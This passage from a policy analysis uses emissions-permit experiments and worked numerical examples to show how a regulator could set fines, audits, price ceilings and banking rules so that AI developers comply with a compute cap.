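The markets also directed production largely to the people who earned most from it. Stranlund and colleagues found that even when participants could cheat, they earned at least 96 percent of the maximum possible from the same total production. This agrees with Malik's theory and is mildly reassuring for a compute market, which might have no more than eight large traders. But the participants were of similar size and didn't know one another's costs, so none could easily have dominated the market.

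### When participants can save permits

*Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports on 16 experimental markets with 128 students at Purdue University. After participants planned their pollution, a random shock changed it by up to two units. They could then trade again before reporting to an inspector. In half the markets, they could save unused permits for later rounds.

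The audits depended on each participant's record. Everyone started in a lenient group, with a 30 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 60 laboratory dollars a unit. Anyone who paid a fine moved to a strict group, where the chance was 50 percent and the fine was 150. They could return to the lenient group only by passing an inspection.

The chance to return makes the strict group more effective than its fine alone. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the lenient and strict groups, F for the fine and β for the chance of another round, complying in the strict group pays as long as

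p ≤ π₂F₂ + π₂β(π₂F₂ − π₁F₁) / [1 − β(1 − π₁)]

The expected fine in the strict group is only 75, but returning to the lenient group is worth another 57, so participants gain by complying at permit prices up to 132. In the lenient group, they gain only at prices up to 18. With permits at around 90, the theory therefore predicts that participants would violate in the lenient group and comply in the strict one.

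Being in the strict group raised the probability of compliance by 28 percentage points. But a system like this allows the first violation to deter the next. That might suit a regulator with few inspectors and many small polluters, but not one facing a developer that needs only one large training run not covered by permits.

Higher permit prices led to more violations, as the theory predicts. An earlier experiment by the same economists found that violations increase gradually as cheating becomes more profitable, with no jump when it first becomes profitable. A regulator that sets its fine slightly too low should therefore expect some developers to evade before others, which would give it some warning.

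Letting participants save permits made prices much steadier but lowered the probability of compliance by 11 percentage points. The average price change after a shock was between 6 and 11 laboratory dollars, compared with 18 to 28 when unused permits expired. Average pollution exceeded the cap in all eight markets with saving and in only half of those without. Cason and Gangadharan call this somewhat puzzling, because participants who couldn't save permits could still cheat by selling too many of them.

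Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, separated holding too few permits from underreporting production, two violations that Cason and Gangadharan had punished with the same fine. A participant who hides a unit of production can save the permit that would have covered it, so even someone with plenty of permits has a reason to underreport.

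The 72 students traded over six rounds, and halfway through, the number of new permits fell from 68 a round to 16, which gave them a strong reason to save permits. For each missing permit, a participant paid only $20, about a quarter of the expected permit price, but also lost a permit from the next allocation. In the final round, which had no next allocation, the fine was $100. Participants who filed a false report paid $60 a unit if an audit found it.

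| Share of decisions | 70% audits | 35% audits |
|---|---|---|
| Too few permits | 4% | 8% |
| False report | 8% | 27% |

The small fine for missing permits worked because the make-good rule required participants to give up any missing permits in the next round, so they gained little by going without them in the current one. Halving the audits mainly led participants to file false reports. A regulator that checked only whether participants held enough permits would have seen compliance fall from 96 to 92 percent and might have concluded that the scheme was still working.

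Participants were more honest than financial incentives alone would explain. At the lower audit rate, 73 percent of reports were true, even though, with permits at about $70, hiding a unit brought an expected gain of about $45 and an expected fine of only $21. (The paper puts the gain at more than three times the expected fine, but that calculation uses a fine of about $42 instead of $60.)

### When the form of the penalty changes

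Restiani and Betz (2010) varied the penalty. Their participants, also students, could comply by buying permits at auction or by making an irreversible investment to cut pollution. Some faced a fixed fine, set at either 1.2 or 3 times the predicted permit price. Others had to make good each missing permit with either one or three permits. A fifth treatment combined a make-good rule with a fine of 1.2 times the auction price.

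In theory, any fine above the permit price was enough to make participants comply in this market, so it tests open shortages more than hidden ones. But Restiani and Betz found that the higher fixed fine produced more compliance than the lower one. The make-good rule gave stronger incentives to comply than the other penalties, and raising it from one permit to three made no clear difference. The form of the penalty didn't affect the auction price.

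These results support combining a make-good rule with a fine well above the permit price under a compute cap. The experiments didn't test whether a price-linked penalty can collapse along with the permit price.

### From students to AI developers

Most of these experiments date from 2004 to 2011, and nobody appears to have run one on compute permits. They are most useful for checking the direction of an effect. In the experiments, stronger enforcement reduced violations and raised the permit price, as predicted. If students with a simple screen and a known audit rate had ignored the expected fine, there would be little reason to think it governs a developer's decisions.

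The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. A participant who earns $14 in two hours gives up very little by being honest, while the developer in the invented example saves $80 million by leaving 20,000 units uncovered. Practice also matters, because in the 2011 experiment the extra production under weak enforcement was too small to distinguish from chance the first time participants went through the six rounds, but was clear by the third. Developers will have lawyers and accountants to do the same calculation, so a regulator planning a tighter cap should use the theory's 43 percent for a market like this one and not count on the higher shares that students produced.

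Participants also learned the exact chance of an audit from the instructions, but a developer has to guess it, and that guess may be far from the regulator's estimate.

The lack of data on participants who run out of money is a more serious gap. Stranlund and colleagues dropped four of the 54 six-round runs in which cheating was possible, because a participant had gone bankrupt after failing to cover a deduction of permits. That is reasonable in a study of ordinary compliance, but it excludes the participants most like the developers a compute regulator would worry about most, those that can't pay the fine or don't expect to be around when it is due. Participants also couldn't win a race that made the fine irrelevant, or change the rules, as a government can. And they could all produce less in the next round at no loss, whereas a developer that switches off chips it has bought loses most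 of their value.

Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, describes another use for these markets, which is testing rules that are too complicated for theory. A compute regulator could try out its draft penalty on people who do compliance work for AI companies, without telling them the audit rate. It could also set the fine at four times the permit price, audit only 20 percent of the time, and see whether the price collapses. These experiments would be cheap by the standards of AI policy. At the average payments Murphy and Stranlund reported, participants in the 27 markets in their 2006 paper received about $4,400 in total, not counting the training sessions.

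## Keeping developers compliant as compute gets scarcer

A penalty that is large enough when the cap takes effect can be too small a year later, because demand for compute keeps growing. Suppose developers in the larger invented market become willing to pay $4,000 more for every unit. The demand curve for permits moves from p = 10,000 − 1,000·E to

p = 14,000 − 1,000·E

with E in millions, as before. The cap is still 6 million units, but the permit price needed to hold it doubles from $4,000 to $8,000. At 25 percent detection, the smallest sufficient fine rises from $16,000 to $32,000. A regulator that keeps the $16,000 fine has to find 50 percent of uncovered compute instead. It could also do some of each, for example with a $24,000 fine and a one-in-three chance of detection.

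If the regulator changes nothing, the permit price stays at $4,000 and developers run 10 million units, 4 million of them uncovered.

### Selling extra permits at a price ceiling

The regulator can also stop the permit price from reaching $8,000 by setting a price ceiling. It sells extra permits at a fixed price to anyone who wants them, so nobody needs to pay more. As long as the ceiling is below the expected penalty, a permit is cheaper than evasion.

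The table compares the options at 25 percent detection. (The fines are the exact break-even amounts, so real ones would have to be slightly higher.)

| Response to higher demand | Fine | Permit price | Permits issued | Actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $4,000 | 6 million | 10 million |
| Ceiling of $4,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Ceiling of $6,000 and a higher fine | $24,000 | $6,000 | 8 million | 8 million |
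| Higher fine only | $32,000 | $8,000 | 6 million | 6 million |

With a ceiling of $4,000, the regulator has to sell 4 million permits beyond the cap. Everyone complies, but developers run as much compute as they would have if the regulator had done nothing. The regulator at least knows about the extra units, and it earns $16 billion from the permits instead of pursuing evaders for fines.

A weak penalty also limits the permit price, and some economists have suggested using one instead of a price ceiling. Stranlund, in his 2011 review, prefers an explicit ceiling with full enforcement. Punishing violators is expensive, and widespread violations could turn the public against the companies. Keeping the expected penalty fixed also wastes audits when permits are cheap. At a permit price of $2,000, for example, a $16,000 fine is enough to deter violations if 12.5 percent of them are detected.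 And a weak penalty can't push companies to cut further when cutting turns out to be easy. A regulator can do that by adding a price floor, at which it buys permits back.

With a fixed fine, the regulator has to audit more whenever permits get more expensive, so an uncertain permit price makes the audit budget uncertain too. Stranlund and Moffitt (2014), in *Enforcement and price controls in emissions trading*, find that the best policy then allows more pollution than it otherwise would. If the fine rises and falls with the permit price, enforcement costs no longer affect the best choice of cap or price ceiling.

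Results for price-linked fines were less encouraging in a laboratory market. Stranlund (2019), in *Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets*, reports that when the expected fine was fixed, shocks to participants' costs led to many violations. Tying the chance of an audit to the average permit price nearly eliminated violations, although the amount of auditing then varied with the price. Tying the fine to the price reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Some participants sold permits cheaply, presumably to lower the fine.

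A large AI developer would have a strong incentive to push down the average permit price if fines were tied to it. Suppose the fine for each uncovered unit is four times the average price, the chance of detection is 25 percent, and a developer has 1 million uncovered units. Lowering the average price by $100 would reduce its expected fines by $100 million. A minimum fine set in dollars would limit this gain.

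A real market in India provides some evidence. In a design brief for a market in particulate pollution, Greenstone (2012) recommended a fine of twice the permit price and a price ceiling high enough that factories wouldn't mainly rely on it to comply, but low enough to prevent financial distress and violations at the heaviest polluters. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, later ran such a market in a large city in Gujarat and randomly assigned factories to it. They found that factories in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time, while compliance with ordinary pollution standards was only 66 percent. The factories had continuous monitors, which make a fine of twice the price much more effective than it would be for hidden chips. The experiment also tested the market as a whole, so it can't show how much the ceiling contributed.

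### Whether a safety limit should have a ceiling

The best argument for a ceiling on permit prices is political, because a government facing a sudden jump in prices might otherwise suspend the cap altogether. When permit prices jumped in Los Angeles, the regulator took the power plants out of the market. A ceiling lets the government decide in advance how much to concede. It also limits the fine needed to keep developers compliant. If permits can never cost more than $6,000 and violations are detected 25 percent of the time, a fixed fine just above $24,000 is enough, however much demand grows.

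Demand for compute is likely to jump when AI systems become much more capable, which may be when a safety limit matters most. A price ceiling would release the most extra permits at that moment. A regulator can make up for extra carbon emissions by cutting more later, because climate damage depends mostly on total emissions over decades. Tightening a compute cap later would not remove a dangerous model that developers had already trained with the extra permits.

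An unlimited ceiling therefore seems wrong for a cap meant to prevent dangerous training runs. It would suit Bornstein and Bedi's proposal better, since they mainly want to reduce emissions.

A limited reserve is a compromise. Slides on carbon markets from the Farm Foundation, an American agricultural policy group, distinguish between new permits and those borrowed from future caps, and between limited and unlimited supplies. Borrowed permits preserve the total over several years, but not the limit in any one year. A regulator that considers 6 million units the safe maximum could instead issue 5.5 million permits and keep 500,000 in reserve. Once the reserve is sold, the permit price can rise freely, so the fine still has to exceed the permit price under a cap of 6 million.

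Large developers could also try to trigger the release of the reserve. With 5.5 million permits in the invented market, the price is $8,500. Suppose the regulator auctions all 500,000 reserve permits, with no minimum price, as soon as the market price reaches $9,000. The price then falls to $8,000. A developer that needs a million permits could spend an extra $50 million by paying $9,000 for the first 100,000, then save $450 million by buying the rest at $8,000. The Farm Foundation slides describe this kind of manipulation as a bigger problem when companies have short planning horizons and large market shares, both of which are likely in frontier AI. Selling reserve permits only at the trigger price would remove most of the gain.

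### Saving permits and borrowing them

If developers can save permits, a future cut in the cap raises the permit price today. Suppose the cap is 6 million this year and will be 4 million next year, while demand stays the same. Without saving, permits cost $8,000 this year and $10,000 next year. With saving, developers buy extra permits this year to use next year, until the gap between the two prices equals the interest they could have earned on the money. At 10 percent interest, they save about 570,000 permits, and the prices become roughly $8,570 and $9,430. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the smallest sufficient fine rises from $32,000 to about $34,300 this year, even though the cap doesn't fall until next year.

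Banning saving also has drawbacks. Companies couldn't carry permits from the first period of the EU carbon market into the second, and the Farm Foundation slides show the price of first-period permits falling to €0.01 in 2007. But unlimited saving is risky under a safety cap. If developers save a million permits a year for three years, they can legally run 9 million units in the fourth year under a cap of 6 million. Bornstein and Bedi would allow saving, but their mathematical model covers a single year and leaves saving out. One solution is to discount saved permits heavily once the total saved passes a limit, as an American programme for nitrogen oxides did.

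Borrowing permits from future years lowers the permit price now and raises it later. Under a falling cap, most developers would rather save permits than borrow them. A developer that borrows heavily probably values compute far more this year than next, as a developer in a race would, and it may no longer exist when repayment is due. A regulator could require a deposit for borrowed permits or ban borrowing.

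A make-good rule already works like a loan of next year's permits. Stranlund and colleagues show that the fine φ for an admitted shortage then only has to satisfy

φ ≥ p − β·p′

where p′ is next year's permit price and β is the value today of a dollar next year. If developers are saving permits, the right-hand side is about zero, so almost any fine is enough.

Hidden compute is a bigger problem, because a developer can save the permits it avoids using. If an audit finds a hidden unit, the developer loses the permit and pays a fine g for the false report. A developer with enough permits reports truthfully when

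g ≥ (1 − π)·β·p′/π

When next year's permit is worth $4,000 today and π, the detection probability, is 25 percent, g has to be at least $12,000. When the permit is worth $8,000, g has to be $24,000. For a developer that is also short of permits, the condition becomes

g ≥ (1 − π)·(φ + β·p′)/π

If regulators detect 25 percent of false reports, every extra $1,000 on the fine for an admitted permit shortage requires another $3,000 on the fine for a false report to keep developers reporting honestly. Stranlund, Costello and Chavez (*Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable*, 2005) therefore recommend a high penalty for false reports, tied to the permit price, instead of the high penalties for missing permits that several programmes use.

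Saving permits also lets past evasion weaken a future cut. If developers hide 1 million units in each of two easy years, they have 2 million extra permits when the cap tightens. They can then run 2 million units above the new cap with a permit for each one, and auditors could detect the violation only by checking the earlier years.

### Warning signs of evasion

If the permit price doesn't rise after a cut in the cap, the flat fine may be too small, because a small fine limits what developers will pay for permits. But the price may also stay level because demand has weakened, or because developers expected the cut and had already bid the price up.

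The second explanation is easy to check. If it is correct, the price should have risen when the regulator announced the cut, and the permit register should show a stock of saved permits. If demand has weakened, chip rents should also have fallen in countries outside the scheme. If foreign rents hold steady and data centres at home use as much electricity as before the cut, evasion is the more likely explanation. Better price data would help with these checks. According to GARP (2026), the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange announced plans in May for compute futures based on a chip rental index, and its rival CME Group is working on similar products.

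The regulator should also compare surrendered permits with independent counts of chips and power. Suppose it estimates from manufacturers' records that the invented market has 8 million H100-equivalents, but developers surrender only 6 million permits. The other 2 million units may be running without permits, or their owners may have switched them off, exported them or scrapped them. Errors in converting between chip types could also produce a gap.

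Electricity data can help distinguish between some of these explanations, because 2 million running H100s would draw roughly 3 gigawatts, including their servers and cooling. Inspectors can also check a random sample of the chips that owners say are off. If 50 out of 1,000 are running, about 100,000 of the 2 million probably are. For exported chips, the regulator can ask the importing country for its import records.

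Europe's experience with refrigerant gases shows how hard it can be to interpret such comparisons. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *The EU is on track for meeting its HFC phase-down obligation* gives an official figure of 111.8 million tonnes for bulk imports in 2018, while the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency estimated 119 million. The agency argued that the official figure ignored illegal trade. The European Commission also recognised that two sets of records can match even when illegal gas bypasses both.

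Surveys can detect illegal trade that the records miss. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Doors Wide Open* reports that more than 80 percent of the companies surveyed knew of or suspected illegal trade, and that 72 percent had seen or been offered refrigerant in illegal disposable cylinders. These answers don't measure the amount of illegal trade, and legal traders have an interest in complaining about smugglers. But a compute regulator could ask cloud companies and engineers similar questions every year and watch for a sudden rise in the share who had been offered compute without permits.

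A permit price close to the expected penalty may also be a sign of evasion, because evasion keeps the price from rising above the penalty. But the two can also match by coincidence when everyone complies. In the original invented market, both were $4,000 and every developer complied.

To tell whether developers are complying or evading, the regulator can raise the fine and watch the permit price. If it raises the fine from $16,000 to $20,000 and everyone was already complying, the price stays at $4,000. If developers were evading, some of them buy permits and the price rises to $5,000. In the market with higher demand, the larger fine also reduces actual compute from 10 million to 9 million units.

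Developers act on their own estimate of the detection probability. If the permit price seems stuck at $3,000 under a $16,000 fine, they may believe that the regulator finds only about 19 percent of uncovered compute.

### Spending a limited enforcement budget

In the earlier example, there are 40 developers and each audit costs $2 million. If the developers are all the same size, the fine is $16,000 and the permit price is $8,000, the regulator needs to audit half of them each year, which costs $40 million. With only $30 million, it can afford 15 audits.

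If the regulator spreads its 15 audits evenly, every developer faces an expected penalty of $6,000 a unit and actual compute is 8 million units. If it uses all 15 on 30 of the developers, the other ten have no reason to hold permits and run 3.5 million units without any. The 30 developers subject to audit use all 6 million permits, bringing the total to 9.5 million. Stranlund thinks leaving some companies unpoliced could save money only in very limited circumstances.

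In Murphy and Stranlund (2007), the regulator aims to put its effort where it reduces violations most, which isn't necessarily where violations are largest. For compute, that is often where detection is weakest, such as at unregistered sites. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats verifying declared training compute and looking for undeclared training runs as separate tasks, and a regulator needs a budget for each.

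Christoph suggests using revenue from permit auctions to pay for audits. Selling 6 million permits at $8,000 each would raise $48 billion, more than a thousand times the $40 million that the audits cost. A fixed share of this revenue would keep pace with the need for audits, because when the permit price doubles under a fixed fine, the number of audits needed doubles too. Giving permits away would forgo this revenue. Since a regulator needs time to train more inspectors, the fine should rise automatically with the permit price while the audit staff catches up.

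### Why enforcement should come before the cut

Suppose the regulator has raised the expected penalty to $8,000, everyone complies with the cap of 6 million units, and the regulator wants to cut the cap to 4 million. The permit price needed to hold the new cap is $10,000. If the regulator cuts the cap first, developers still run 6 million units, 2 million of them without permits, and it has to find those units and collect fines from companies that have got used to evading. If it first raises the fine from $32,000 to $40,000, the expected penalty rises to $10,000. The permit price and the amount of compute don't change, because everyone is already complying, and developers still comply when the cap is cut.

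Europe's refrigerant market shows the risk of tightening a cap before enforcement is in place. According to industry reports in *Doors Wide Open*, member states had no effective enforcement at the time of the large cut in 2018. Smuggling followed quickly, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Europe's most chilling crime* describes. The EU did not toughen its rules on fines until 2024.

Developers also need notice of a cut in the cap, because switching off a chip they already own saves only $2,000 a year. If they own 6 million chips when the cap suddenly falls to 4 million, the last permitted unit is worth $30,000 to its user. The permit price could jump to $28,000, and at 25 percent detection the fine would have to be $112,000. If a fifth of the chips wear out each year and owners don't replace them, the stock falls to 4 million in about 20 months, and a fine of $40,000 is then enough.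 Announcing the cut can raise the price of permits that developers can save for later, so the regulator should strengthen enforcement first.

A regulator planning to tighten the cap could work through these steps in order:

1. Estimate actual compute from chip and power records, and investigate any gap between it and surrendered permits.
2. Forecast the permit price for the period after the announcement and for the period after the cut.
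3. Raise the fine or the audit rate until the expected penalty is above both forecasts, even where detection is weakest.
4. Watch the permit price. If it rises as enforcement gets stricter, developers were probably evading, so keep strengthening enforcement until the price stops responding.
5. Fix the size of any reserve, keeping the total number of permits within the safety limit, and set limits on saving and borrowing.
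6. Announce the cut early enough for developers to stop replacing chips.
7. Cut the cap, and postpone any further cut until independent records show that actual compute has fallen.
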